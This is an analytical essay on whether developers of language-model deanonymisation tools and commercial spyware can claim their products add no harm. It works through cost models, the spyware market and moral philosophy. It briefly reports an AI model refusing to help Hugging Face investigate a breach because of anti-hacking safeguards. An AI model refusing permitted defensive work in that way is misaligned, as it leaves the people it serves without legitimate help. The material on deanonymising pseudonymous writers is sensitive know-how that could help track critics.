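
Suppose an agency has $100,000 and a list of more pseudonymous critics than it can investigate. An investigator needs four hours per account at $50 an hour, or $200. A language model costs $4 per account, the top of the range in the Hacker News study. Both succeed and fail at the rates in that study. The budget, the four hours and the assumption that investigators do exactly as well as the model are invented.

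| | Investigators only | Model only | Model, plus an hour's human check of each name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per account | $200 | $4 | about $41 |
| Accounts tried | 500 | 25,000 | about 2,430 |
| Correct identifications | about 330 | about 16,700 | about 1,600 |
| Wrong identifications | about 40 | about 1,850 | none, if the check catches every error |

The kind of capacity is the same in the first two columns, since the agency could already unmask a pseudonymous critic. But the tool lets it reach fifty times as many accounts, 25,000 instead of 500. A developer who told the agency's critics that the tool changed nothing would be wrong about the 24,500 accounts the agency could not have reached without it.

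The last column assumes that an investigator can confirm or reject a name in an hour. An agency that pays for this check reaches about five times as many people as it did without the tool. The tool adds most for an agency that skips the check because it doesn't care whether it has the right person, so it is worth finding out before a sale whether a customer cares.

The success rate hardly affects the comparison as long as it is the same for both methods. At the 3.4% that Wen and Li could verify, the model would identify about 860 people and the investigators 17. The errors are harder to predict. In the Hacker News test, every account belonged to someone the researchers knew to be identifiable. On a real list, many accounts would belong to people no method could find, and each of those accounts is another chance to accuse the wrong person. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared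 in the search results but a model failed to choose them, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

A defender of the own-capacity version can fairly reply that investigators could also try all 25,000 accounts, for $5 million. That would take about 38 full-time agents for a year, on Bankston and Soltani's figure of 2,600 working hours per agent, and plenty of governments could afford them. If this government would have hired them, the tool saved it $4.9 million and exposed nobody new. Its past staffing is evidence of whether it would have. A ministry that has employed three people on this work for a decade, and never asked for more, was probably not about to hire 35 more, and it would also have had to trust all of them to keep quiet.

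The tool adds the same capacity for lawful uses. A fraud squad could investigate fifty times as many anonymous sellers of fake medicines, so a large increase in capacity isn't in itself a reason to condemn a tool. But it does mean the developer can't use the argument that the tool makes no difference to treat the customer's intentions as somebody else's concern.

### "Already available" and "trivial"

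Lermen and colleagues justified publishing their study by arguing that the capability was already available and that a warning would be valuable. Once warned, people can reveal less about themselves, websites can limit bulk downloads of user data, and AI companies can watch for misuse. The researchers conceded "some risk of accelerating misuse developments" and withheld their processed data and code.

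There is good evidence that the capability is available. Two of the five best performers in Wen and Li's tests used open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run without a company monitoring their use. Instructions to respect privacy cut the average success rate on 143 selected transcripts from 75% to 22%, but someone running their own model can leave them out.

The fear that releasing the code would make such attacks trivial is consistent with this if it takes work to turn a general-purpose model into something that identifies people reliably.

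Suppose that building a working system takes $20,000 of an engineer's time and that running it costs $4 per account. For an agency with 25,000 targets, the building work adds 80 cents per account. For a small-town police chief with ten targets, it adds $2,000 each, and the chief probably wouldn't build the system. Releasing the code would bring both figures close to zero. The agency would barely notice the saving, but the police chief could now afford the system, as could a stalker with one target. Withholding code therefore does little to hold back a national intelligence service. The availability version of the argument is strongest for the richest and most determined users, and a developer can't extend it to everyone else.

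Withholding the code also becomes less of an obstacle over time. Lermen and colleagues expect future models to let practically any hostile actor carry out such attacks. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that people without training can already get language models to write complex hacking tools. If a model could rebuild the missing software for $200, the police chief's extra cost would fall from $2,000 per target to $20. Withholding the code delays attacks, and how much the delay helps depends on whether websites and their users take that time to protect themselves.

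The warning also helps new pseudonymous bloggers more than established ones. Someone who starts a blog next year can leave out her city and her job. People who have blogged for ten years are the most exposed to the published method and among the least able to protect themselves, because deleting their posts won't delete any copies that a government may have made.

Wen and Li also justify publication by noting that the models are publicly available. They told Anthropic about the interviewees they had identified, but did not publish the names, the artificial transcripts or the answers to them. They withheld the real matches partly because some might be wrong and point to innocent people. They are designing a controlled-access service where other researchers could run tests.

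### How security researchers decide what to release

People who write hacking tools have argued about this since the 1990s. Supporters of full disclosure publish a flaw or a tool to force software companies to react. Supporters of responsible disclosure tell the company privately and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw. One reader of the Hacker News study made this comparison, saying it was better for well-meaning researchers to do it first.

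The comparison with computer security is only partly apt, because disclosure there works best when somebody can repair the flaw, and there is no similar fix for what millions of people have already written about themselves. The ability to find flaws, which is useful to attackers, also helped Mozilla defend its Firefox browser because Mozilla could change the software. It identified 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, against a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, and its engineers credited an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, with many of them.

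Happe and colleagues explain that an AI agent built to break into computers can attack many different systems, so its makers have no single company to warn. They hold that a developer should withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier for malicious users significantly more than it helps defenders. They also argue that where attackers already have the advantage, even a minor improvement with no scientific novelty can be alarming if it makes attacks cheaper. Surveillance developers who say they only automate what detectives have always done should take that point seriously.

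Happe and colleagues generally favour open models for defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company wanted an AI model to help investigate. Its preferred model refused because of safeguards against hacking, so it used an open-weight model instead. For models with strong hacking abilities, however, Happe and colleagues recommend access through a controlled service that checks who its customers are. They expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term.

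Most researchers in this field have been less careful than the debate suggests. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) audited papers that presented AI agents for breaking into computers, and the survey now covers 54 papers up to 2026. In 57% of the papers, the researchers mentioned that others could misuse the work, but they reported a concrete countermeasure in only 15%. Half released their code or attack instructions. Only 7% said they were withholding code or restricting access for security reasons, and another 43% said nothing about release. By this standard, both teams that worked on identifying people were unusually cautious.

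In the audit, 91% of teams described how they had protected their own experiments, for example by running the agent on an isolated network. Those precautions do not protect people later attacked with the published tool. Only two papers warned that the same tool would become more dangerous as language models improved, which could happen without any change to its code. A surveillance product that runs on someone else's model has the same problem, so an estimate of added capacity made at release will soon be too low.

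Conferences have begun to tighten their rules. USENIX Security, a leading conference, now requires researchers to analyse who could suffer from the research and from its publication. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) advises them to include adversaries who might misuse the results, as well as activists and other vulnerable groups. Happe and Cito found that 31% of the papers in their audit had considered adversaries. They doubt that the new rules will change much, because researchers can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without reducing it.

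### When a tool adds almost nothing

Developers who say their tool adds little to what a state can already do are sometimes right. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known experiment with film ratings that Netflix had published without names. The researchers gave AI agents a few of a person's ratings, including some errors, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records belonged to that person. With eight ratings, the agents succeeded 97% to 99% of the time, but a statistical program from 2008 managed over 98%. An agency that had the old program and enough data would gain practically no accuracy by using the agents.

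With only two ratings, the old program found 56% to 60% of people. The better of the two AI models found 79%, and the other did no better than the program. A tool can therefore be valuable where an agency has little data, even if it is redundant where the agency has plenty. The models also worked from plain instructions, whereas specialists had to devise the old program. Ko and colleagues argue that removing names from data once protected people because tracing them, though possible, was expensive. An intelligence service already employed statisticians who could do this work, but a provincial police station did not.

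A tool can also add little when there are few targets. If a small country has only 400 pseudonymous critics, the agency with $100,000 could investigate all of them by hand for $80,000. The model lowers the cost to $1,600 but exposes no additional people, unless the agency spends the savings on other surveillance.

In other cases the bottleneck is something else, such as staffing. An agency with only enough officers to question 300 people a year still can't question more if it has a list of 16,700 names. But it can choose the 300 more carefully and keep the rest of the list until it has more officers.

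A tool also adds nothing when it doesn't work. Ko and colleagues picked 30 anonymised chatbot conversations because they touched on private matters, and gave them to an agent, which could identify one person. Someone who writes little and reveals nothing specific may be as safe from the new method as from the old one.

Finally, a state may want to track a particular person whatever it costs. A government willing to pay $184,800 for a team to follow an opposition leader for four weeks does not need a cheap way to find her, and a vendor can truthfully say that she would have been under surveillance anyway. The same is unlikely to be true of the students who comment on her speeches under false names, since no government would spend that much on each of them.

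## Testing whether another supplier would have stepped in

A tool can give an agency a new power and still change little if the agency would otherwise have bought the same power from another supplier. The claim that it would have done so is a forecast about what one customer would do after a refusal, though vendors tend to present it as certain. The forecast has four parts: how likely a substitute is, how soon it would arrive, how well it would work and what it would cost.

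### Calculating what a refusal changes

The quantity to estimate is the harm the sale adds:

expected added harm = harm with the sale − harm expected without it

Suppose an agency wants spyware for five years and would use it on 200 journalists and activists a year. If the vendor sells, the agency reaches 1,000 people. If the vendor refuses, the agency has an 80% chance of finding an equally good product, but finding it takes a year, so the agency would reach 800 people in the remaining four years. The expected number without the sale is 80% of 800, or 640, so the sale adds an expected 360 people.

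A vendor that considered only the 80% probability would have estimated its contribution at 200 people. The delay accounts for the other 160. The table shows how many people the sale adds for other probabilities and delays.

| Chance of an equal substitute | No delay | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 95% | 50 | 145 | 240 | 430 |
| 80% | 200 | 280 | 360 | 520 |
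| 50% | 500 | 550 | 600 | 700 |

The sale makes no difference only if another supplier would certainly have stepped in immediately. Arguments about replacement are mostly about its probability, but in the original example, a second year of delay raises the number of people harmed because of the sale by as much as a 20-point drop in that probability. Delay matters most in short contracts. With the same 80% chance of replacement and one-year wait, the sale accounts for 60% of the harm under a two-year contract and 28% under a ten-year one.

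The substitute's quality changes the result even more. If the substitute reached only half as many people a year, the expected number without the sale would be 320, and the sale would add 680. Quality can also work in the vendor's favour, as NSO claims when it warns of worse tools from Russia and China. In the original example, though, selling would be the less harmful choice only if the rival's product reached more than 312 people a year instead of 200, and the vendor would need evidence of a difference that large.

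A rival's higher price matters when the buyer's budget is tight, though a rich government would pay the difference. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group that works in West Asia and North Africa, describes a leaked Intellexa order sheet from 2022 that offered ten concurrent phone infections for €8 million. An agency with exactly €8 million could afford only eight concurrent infections from a rival that charged a quarter more. If the agency therefore reached a fifth fewer people, the sale in the example would add 488 people instead of 360.

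For simplicity, the formula assumes that the agency harms nobody while it waits for a substitute. If its officers could reach 30 people a year by other means whenever they had no spyware, the expected number reached without the sale would rise to 694, and the sale would add 306. Once the substitute arrives, the agency may also hack some of the people it missed, in place of others on its list. The total is still lower without the sale, but a particular journalist may gain only a year, which can be long enough to publish a story or leave the country.

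### Ethiopia's three suppliers

Researchers have linked Ethiopia's government to spyware from three companies, which at first looks like a clear example of one supplier replacing another. *You Only Click Twice* (Citizen Lab, 2013) described an Ethiopian campaign that used FinFisher and may have targeted people linked to an opposition group. Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency, an intelligence body, was a customer of the Italian firm Hacking Team. *Champing at the Cyberbit* (Marczak, Alexander and colleagues, 2017) found operators in Ethiopia using a product from Cyberbit, an Israeli company.

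The first two suppliers overlapped, however. Human Rights Watch (2015) reviewed leaked emails showing that Hacking Team was selling to the agency as early as 2011, with contracts worth $1 million in 2012. That was before Citizen Lab exposed the FinFisher campaign, so Hacking Team was not replacing FinFisher. If Hacking Team had refused, the Ethiopian government might still have had FinFisher. But the agency's willingness to spend $1 million on a second product suggests that it expected the product to add something to what it already had.

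Governments often buy several products together. Feldstein and Kot cite an Egyptian opposition politician whose phone contained both Pegasus and Predator. Marczak and colleagues report that Panama alleged its former president had directed the purchase of both Pegasus and Cyberbit's product. A leaked Hacking Team email suggests that governments do this because NSO's spyware worked only on mobile phones, while another product handled computers. Two companies may therefore be selling different parts of one system, and if either refused to sell, the customer would lack that part.

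The next gap in Ethiopia was short, and the original vendor closed it. On 12 February 2014 Citizen Lab reported that someone had used what appeared to be Hacking Team's spyware against journalists at Ethiopian Satellite Television, a station run by exiles. Citizen Lab's *Hacking Team Reloaded?* (2015) records about six weeks with no visible activity on the attacker's servers. In April the servers apparently received an update, and by November the same attacker was trying newer versions of the spyware on the station's staff.

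Hacking Team's supply to the Ethiopian agency broke off more seriously in 2015. The agency had let its licence expire by July, when someone published 400 gigabytes of the company's internal files. The two sides had been negotiating a new contract worth at least $700,000. Hacking Team (2015) said it had suspended the relationship in 2014 and ended it early in 2015, but the emails show that the agency still had access after March 2015 and that the company then issued it a temporary licence.

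Cyberbit's product first appears on 30 May 2016, nearly eleven months after the leak, in an email to Jawar Mohammed, who ran the Oromia Media Network, a US-based broadcaster. In the five-year example, if a replacement were certain to arrive after eleven months, the original sale would still add about 183 people out of 1,000. The case can therefore illustrate why the first supplier's refusal would have mattered, even though the government did find another.

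The eleven-month gap is a rough estimate. The Ethiopian operators may have used Cyberbit's product earlier on people whom nobody has identified, or bought it while they still had Hacking Team's. They may also have used another tool in between. If they had none, they were without spyware for the first six months of the protests that began in the Oromia region in November 2015. Security forces killed more than 1,000 people over the following year. They could do that without spyware, but not having it could have protected organisers abroad and their contacts at home.

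The substitute was crude and relied on emails persuading people to install a fake update for Adobe Flash, a program for playing video. Jawar received eleven of these emails in less than five months and forwarded one to Citizen Lab. Yet Marczak and colleagues saw infected computers connecting from 20 countries, so the product still worked on many people.

Bad publicity does not seem to have deterred Cyberbit. Citizen Lab had been publishing evidence of Ethiopian abuses since 2013, and its *Commercial Spyware* (2017) accused the industry of knowingly supplying "repeat offenders". This is a reason to raise any estimate of the chance that another supplier would step in, since a customer's terrible reputation may deter the vendor making the estimate without deterring the next one.

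### The inventory and its gaps

Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, surveyed the whole market for the Carnegie Endowment. They counted at least 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies, that had bought spyware or phone-extraction tools from companies between 2011 and 2023. Hacking Team's products were in use in 41 countries in 2015, but the company never recovered from the leak and found few new clients under its later name, Memento Labs. FinFisher became insolvent after German authorities raided it, and had shut down by March 2022. Global sales hardly fell, and the buyers moved to newer vendors.

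Feldstein and Kot conclude that demand is high enough to give other suppliers a financial reason to fill any gap. That seems broadly right about governments in general, but it is weaker evidence that another supplier would have stepped in after a particular refusal. Governments would also have moved from old vendors to new ones if the new products were better. NSO could infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything, and a satisfied Hacking Team customer might have switched for that reason alone.

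If a government loses its vendor and buys from another, researchers may catch it again and record a replacement, but if it gives up, they have nothing to find. The inventory would therefore make replacement look more reliable than it is, although some governments have probably replaced a vendor without anyone noticing. It also doesn't measure how long each buyer waited, which the example shows can matter a great deal.

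Even Feldstein and Kot describe a second tier of suppliers below companies such as NSO, made up of small firms and hackers for hire, some of whom repackage free code. A hacking group in Pakistan downloaded its phone spyware from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and changed it only slightly. Tools like these are far less capable than NSO's Pegasus. Feldstein and Kot say it would be a good result if regulation forced Egypt or the United Arab Emirates to use them instead. A vendor of top-tier spyware that says its customers could always go elsewhere should specify whether they could get equally capable tools or only second-tier ones.

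Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* reports that Google's researchers have linked Intellexa to at least 15 of the 70 zero-day exploits they have documented since 2021. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed or may not know about. If one vendor accounts for more than a fifth of the exploits Google has documented, its customers might not find the same quality from another supplier.

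### How many suppliers there really are

The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* project maps the companies and people behind the spyware trade. In its second edition, Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) counted 561 entities in 46 countries between 1992 and 2024. They had added 130 since the first edition, 43 of them founded in 2024.

Most of the 561 entities don't sell spyware, so the total overstates how many alternatives a disappointed customer has. The 130 additions comprise 55 individuals, 34 investors, 18 partners, 10 suppliers, seven subsidiaries, two holding companies and only four vendors. An investor can help a new vendor start, and a supplier can sell it a missing component, so the long list is evidence that the industry can rebuild itself, but it is much weaker evidence of how many companies could deliver a working product next month.

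Middlemen further complicate the count of suppliers because several may sell the same product, and none of them can help a customer if the product's only maker withdraws. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) draws on interviews with people in the trade to distinguish brokers, who often sell single components such as exploits, from resellers, who repackage whole products and may add training and support. Graham and colleagues had previously identified ten brokers or resellers of spyware in Mexico alone, and Mexican government documents show that agencies there obtained Pegasus through such firms.

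Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, reports that some middlemen have arranged sales that export controls would otherwise have prevented. A broker with a rare contact in a ministry, or a company in a country with lax rules, may be the only reason a sale happens. But commissions can also push up prices, so a broker who makes a sale possible may also reduce how much a poor agency can buy.

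Roberts and colleagues give limited in-house capacity as one reason states buy these products. James Sadowski, an analyst at Google, says in Decipher's *Google* (2026) that such capabilities once took "immense investment in time, money, and skill" to develop internally. The argument that another supplier would have stepped in therefore matters more for customers who can't build spyware themselves. It also follows that if several vendors withdrew together, many of those customers could not fall back on their own engineers.

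### What blacklisting and sanctions did to the market

American sanctions offer a rough test of what happens when a government disrupts a supplier. In 2021 the United States put NSO and Candiru on the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with those listed. By early 2023 NSO was close to bankruptcy, according to Feldstein and Kot, and many governments had come to favour Predator, from the rival company Cytrox. This supports the replacement version, but the United States then put Intellexa, the group that includes Cytrox, on the same list in July 2023. In March and September 2024 the Treasury also imposed financial sanctions on people and companies connected with Intellexa.

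Predator activity appeared to fall after the sanctions and the publicity around them. But by 5 September 2024, researchers had found new Predator servers and signs of customers in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Infrastructure Returns Following Exposure and Sanctions* (2024) describes. If the March sanctions caused the lull, it lasted six months at most.

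CyberScoop's *Predator spyware activity surfaces in new places with new tricks* says that Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks online threats, reported another resurgence of Predator activity and a new customer in Mozambique, but activity was still below its earlier level. The company's researchers also counted fewer suspected operators than before and thought the sanctions had probably raised Intellexa's costs. They may have missed some operators because Intellexa had changed how it named its web domains, which made its servers harder to find.

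A drop in Predator customers may not mean that fewer governments use spyware. Some of the missing customers may have bought a rival product, which a count of Predator servers would not show. The researchers measured what happened to one vendor's sales, but the harm expected without the sale depends on everything else the agency could do. Similarly, NSO's near-collapse is good evidence that sanctions hurt vendors, but we can infer little from it about how many journalists escaped surveillance.

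Customers can also keep using the tools they already have. Recorded Future's *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* mentions a client of Memento Labs that reportedly continued to use products the company had meant to retire. If a supplier leaves the market without disabling existing copies of its tools, its exit may have little effect until phone makers fix the flaws those tools exploit.

Investors also continued to fund the industry. Graham and colleagues found that the number of American investors in their sample rose from 11 to 31 in 2024. In early 2025 the American company Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, although Candiru had been on the Entity List, which restricts trade, for more than three years.

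On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of the people it had linked to Intellexa. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* identifies them as Sara Hamou, a specialist in offshore companies; Merom Harpaz, whom officials had called a top executive; and Andrea Gambazzi, who owned a company that processed transactions for the group. The Treasury told Reuters reporter Raphael Satter that all three had shown they were taking steps to separate themselves from Intellexa.

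If that is correct, the decision has a sensible rationale. Sanctions give people a reason to leave a vendor only if those who leave can get off the list. But the Treasury gave no public evidence of the separation, and Google had reported earlier that month that Intellexa was evading restrictions and still selling. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, warned that a hasty removal could lead others in the business to expect few consequences.

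Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Treasury and the State Department on 13 February to request a briefing by 27 February, complaining that officials had ignored an earlier bipartisan request. On 26 February, the Athens court convicted Intellexa's founder and three others, who face up to eight years in prison, according to Rijtano's *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (2026). An executive deciding whether to start a substitute vendor in 2026 therefore had less reason to fear the U.S. Treasury than a year earlier, and more reason to fear a Greek prosecutor. The figures on Predator's partial recovery predate both events, so they can't show which mattered more.

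### Hiring people instead of buying a product

A government can also replace a vendor by hiring people who can do the work. In January 2019 Reuters revealed Project Raven, in which more than a dozen former American intelligence staff helped the United Arab Emirates spy on foreign governments, militants and human rights activists. They brought skills that the Emirati security services had not yet developed, and helped build a hacking unit around those skills.

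One of the unit's targets was the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor. Citizen Lab has also linked attempts to hack him to products from FinFisher, Hacking Team and NSO. When a rich state was that determined to watch him, the chance that another supplier would step in must have been close to 100%. Each of those suppliers could have said, with some justice, that refusing would not have made Mansoor safe.

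Hiring experts did not remove the need for vendors, though. Reuters reported that Raven's operators broke into iPhones with a tool called Karma, which the Emiratis had bought from a foreign supplier. The hacking required both the tool and competent people to operate it. Unless the Americans could also have built Karma, the supplier could not claim that they would have replaced it. Nor could the Americans claim that Karma would have worked without operators.

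Individual staff were easier to replace than the whole group. The American contractor CyberPoint ran the project until 2016, when an Emirati company, DarkMatter, took over. Some of the Americans left rather than change employers, but the hacking continued. An engineer who resigned that year could reasonably have doubted that resigning protected anyone.

How much a resignation achieves depends on how much the team relies on the person who leaves. Imagine a team of 20 that hacks 200 people a year, splitting the work evenly. If one member leaves and the employer takes six months to find an equally good replacement, the team hacks five fewer people. If the team can't work without that member, because nobody else can get past a new phone's defences, it hacks 100 fewer. People with rare skills are therefore the least entitled to say that someone else would do the job.

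Experts can also make themselves replaceable. A foreign specialist who trains ten local recruits may be right to say, two years later, that the unit no longer needs her. Any calculation of what she added has to start before the training, as with IBM's software in China.

Governments can reduce the number of people willing to do this work by making it riskier. In September 2021, three former members of the American intelligence services or military who had worked for an Emirati company agreed to pay about $1.7 million and accept limits on their future employment to avoid prosecution. Such a penalty affects all possible recruits, while one engineer's refusal leaves the others as available as before.

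### Why the sellers cannot all use the same excuse

Suppose that three companies could each serve the agency in the first example, immediately and equally well. Whichever wins the contract can truthfully say that its own refusal would have changed nothing, but only because the other two are willing to sell. The three together cannot say this, because the agency reaches 1,000 people with spyware and would have reached none of them that way if all three had refused.

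The same thing happens with less tidy numbers. In the original example, the vendor added 360 people, and the agency would have been expected to reach the other 640 anyway with a rival's product. If that rival makes the sale instead, it can subtract the people the agency would have hacked with the first vendor's product. When each company counts only the difference it made, nobody counts the 640, although the industry made it possible to hack all 1,000.

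A single firm can reasonably object to being judged by what the whole industry could do, since it does not control the other companies. Whether being replaceable lessens its blame is a separate moral question. But the objection does not defend the industry as a whole, or a government that licenses several of the firms at once. In Feldstein and Kot's inventory, 56 of the 74 governments had bought from companies based in or connected to Israel. An Israeli export official might approve a sale because another Israeli company would otherwise make it, but the same office could block that sale too.

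Vendors move to escape such controls. Sophie in 't Veld, who led a European Parliament inquiry into spyware, said that several companies moved their export departments to Europe, particularly Cyprus, whenever Israel tightened its rules. But European governments can be strict when they choose. Between 2015 and 2017 they approved at least 317 exports of surveillance technology and rejected 14, but in 2019 they refused 81 licences for such items and granted 44. If both Israel and Europe refused, a vendor using this excuse would have to point to suppliers in Russia, China or elsewhere. Those suppliers might well step in, but that forecast needs its own evidence about probability, delay, quality and price. It can't be inferred from how easily one Israeli firm replaces another.

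When a company builds a finished surveillance product because "someone else will," it makes that excuse more likely to be true for the next company, which can cite it as an alternative supplier. A rival's refusal might have delayed the customer by two years before the company entered the market, but might delay it by only two months afterwards.

### How competition increases the total

A company can increase the amount of spyware in use even if all its customers would otherwise have bought from a rival. In a simple example, ten agencies each want one licence. The richest would pay up to €10 million, the next €9 million, and so on down to €1 million, and serving each agency costs a vendor €5 million. If only one vendor exists and it has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at €8 million, where three agencies buy.

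Then a second vendor enters, and the two undercut each other until the price falls to €5 million. Six agencies can now afford a licence. If the newcomer serves the three richest, it can show that all three would have bought from its rival anyway. But the rival sells to the other three, which had no spyware before. A customer-by-customer test would put the newcomer's added harm at zero, even though its entry doubled the number of agencies with spyware.

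Real spyware prices are less uniform, since vendors negotiate each contract separately. If the first vendor could charge each agency the most it was willing to pay, it would have sold to all six before the newcomer arrived, and competition would only have lowered the price. Even then, the savings would leave the agencies money for more licences or staff. When a vendor leaves, prices rise. The richest customers find a replacement, but the poorest may no longer be able to afford one.

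Researchers have no good series of spyware prices to measure this with, and the available evidence is mixed. Feldstein and Kot say cheap and free malware has lowered the cost of mounting an attack, and Sadowski sees advanced tools reaching more customers. But Recorded Future thinks exploits are probably becoming more expensive, particularly for iPhones. Intellexa's rivals need those exploits too, so a customer that loses Predator may find a replacement but get fewer infections for the same money.

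## Deciding whether making no difference excuses the developer

Suppose a spyware vendor could prove that a secret police force would otherwise have hacked the same journalists, on the same days, with a rival's product. Few real vendors could prove this, because products and delivery dates vary so much. Anyone who thinks such proof would excuse the sale is relying on the no-difference argument, the claim that an act is permissible, or at least less wrong, if the same harm would have happened anyway.

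Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. People defended British arms sales to apartheid South Africa in the same way. Glover points out that this argument would also excuse a hired killer, a gas chamber attendant or a police torturer, since somebody else can always be found to do the work. Hardly anyone would accept the excuse from them. But it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes.

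Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, argues that we can't refute the developer's excuse by asking what would happen if every engineer did the same, because the answer depends on how we describe the act. If every engineer built spyware, the results would be dreadful. But this engineer would build it only where somebody equally able would otherwise take the job, and if everyone followed that policy, there would be no more spyware than there is now.

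### Contributions too small to notice

People mean two things when they say their work makes no difference. A programmer who improved one menu in a police database may mean that her contribution was too small to matter. A vendor may admit that its contribution was large, but say that a rival would have made it instead. Philosophers call the vendor's situation pre-emption. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, shows that a good answer to the programmer's excuse can fail against the vendor's.

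Glover's best-known example deals with small contributions. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later they want to do it again, but some have moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed no one, though the villagers go as hungry as before.

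Glover answers with the principle of divisibility, which holds that if a hundred similar acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. If a hundred engineers make equal improvements that together let the police find 500 more protesters, each engineer's share of the harm is equivalent to the police finding five more. The principle applies only to harms that come in degrees. Glover contrasts these with elections, where an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing.

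Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, gives a more recent reply, which takes the form of a proof. A thousand people can each turn up a "discomfort machine" by one level. Level 0 is painless and level 1,000 is horrible, but the victim can't tell any level from the next. Each person says that one more level leaves the victim no worse off, so turning the machine up is permissible. Elga compares two lotteries that decide what happens to the victim:

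- Lottery A picks one of levels 0 to 999, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000.
- Lottery B picks one of levels 1 to 1,000, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000.

Lottery B is lottery A with every result raised by one level. Suppose that one more level never makes the victim worse off, and that an act is permissible if it is certain not to make the victim worse off. Then it is permissible to give the victim B instead of A. Since only the victim's welfare is at stake, B must be no worse than A. But B is plainly worse, because both lotteries give the same chances of levels 1 to 999, and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of horrible discomfort where A has the same chance of no discomfort. At least one of the two assumptions must therefore be false, and the no-difference argument for small contributions needs both.

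This is a strong answer to the programmer, but it doesn't answer the vendor. If a rival would have supplied an identical product, the victim's fate is the same either way, so the vendor's excuse doesn't depend on assuming that tiny increases are harmless. Someone could accept Elga's proof, give up only that assumption, and keep the excuse. Elga says his aim is narrow.

Other philosophers reply to the programmer that her improvement might be the one that makes the system good enough for the police to adopt, and that even a small chance of this is a reason not to make the improvement. Venkatesh shows that this reply also fails in cases of pre-emption, because if a rival is certain to supply the system, the vendor's sale doesn't raise the chance that the police will get it.

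### Side effects of taking the job

Glover replies to the scientist by looking at all the other effects of his decision. A scientist with a conscience who refuses the job can look for useful research instead. The person who takes the job in his place probably wasn't choosing projects by their usefulness, so the world loses less when that person makes weapons. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

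Taking the job can also change the person who takes it. Glover imagines a scientist who accepts and then works as slowly as he can without being sacked. He has to lie constantly to keep up the pretence, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. He may come to feel disgusted with himself, which matters because people generally need some self-respect to behave well.

The political theorist James Christensen argues in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* that a government that refuses to arm a regime has some chance of persuading others to refuse too, and can threaten them with economic penalties. It loses both options if it makes the sale itself.

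One person's decision can also set off what Glover calls a spiral, in which each act makes the next more likely, as when a small party's votes persuade more people to vote for it. If each refusal prompts an average of *r* more, and *r* is below 1, one refusal leads to a total of 1/(1 − *r*), counting the first. That is 1.25 refusals when *r* is 0.2 and five when it is 0.8. Glover admits that we can rarely tell when a spiral will start or how fast it will grow, and nobody has measured *r* for spyware engineers.

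These effects can be negligible. Glover describes an obscure scientist with a large family and little prospect of other work, whose refusal would influence nobody and cause him and his family great hardship. The effects may also be negligible when an unknown programmer ignores a recruiter's email, but not when a senior engineer resigns publicly and explains why. If a sale does have bad side effects, it makes a difference, so looking for them tests the vendor's premise that it makes none. But this doesn't answer what follows morally if the premise is true.

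### George, Jim and integrity

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams rejects the assumption that only outcomes matter. He describes George, a chemist in poor health who can't find a job. George's wife has to work to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a man likely to pursue the research more enthusiastically.

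George's case is harder than the vendor's because his refusal would probably make things worse. A utilitarian, a consequentialist who aims at the greatest total happiness, would tell him to take the job, but Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

In Williams's other example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but objects to treating this as obvious.

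Williams objects that consequentialists make people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If Jim refuses, the villagers' deaths are in a sense a result of his refusal, but Jim doesn't make Pedro shoot, because Pedro acts on his own plans. Williams thinks a person has a special responsibility for his own acts, and that his deepest commitments are more than preferences to add into a total. If George has built his life around opposing these weapons, Williams finds it absurd to expect him to drop that commitment because another chemist's ambitions have changed which choice has the best consequences. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the connection between what George does and what he most deeply believes.

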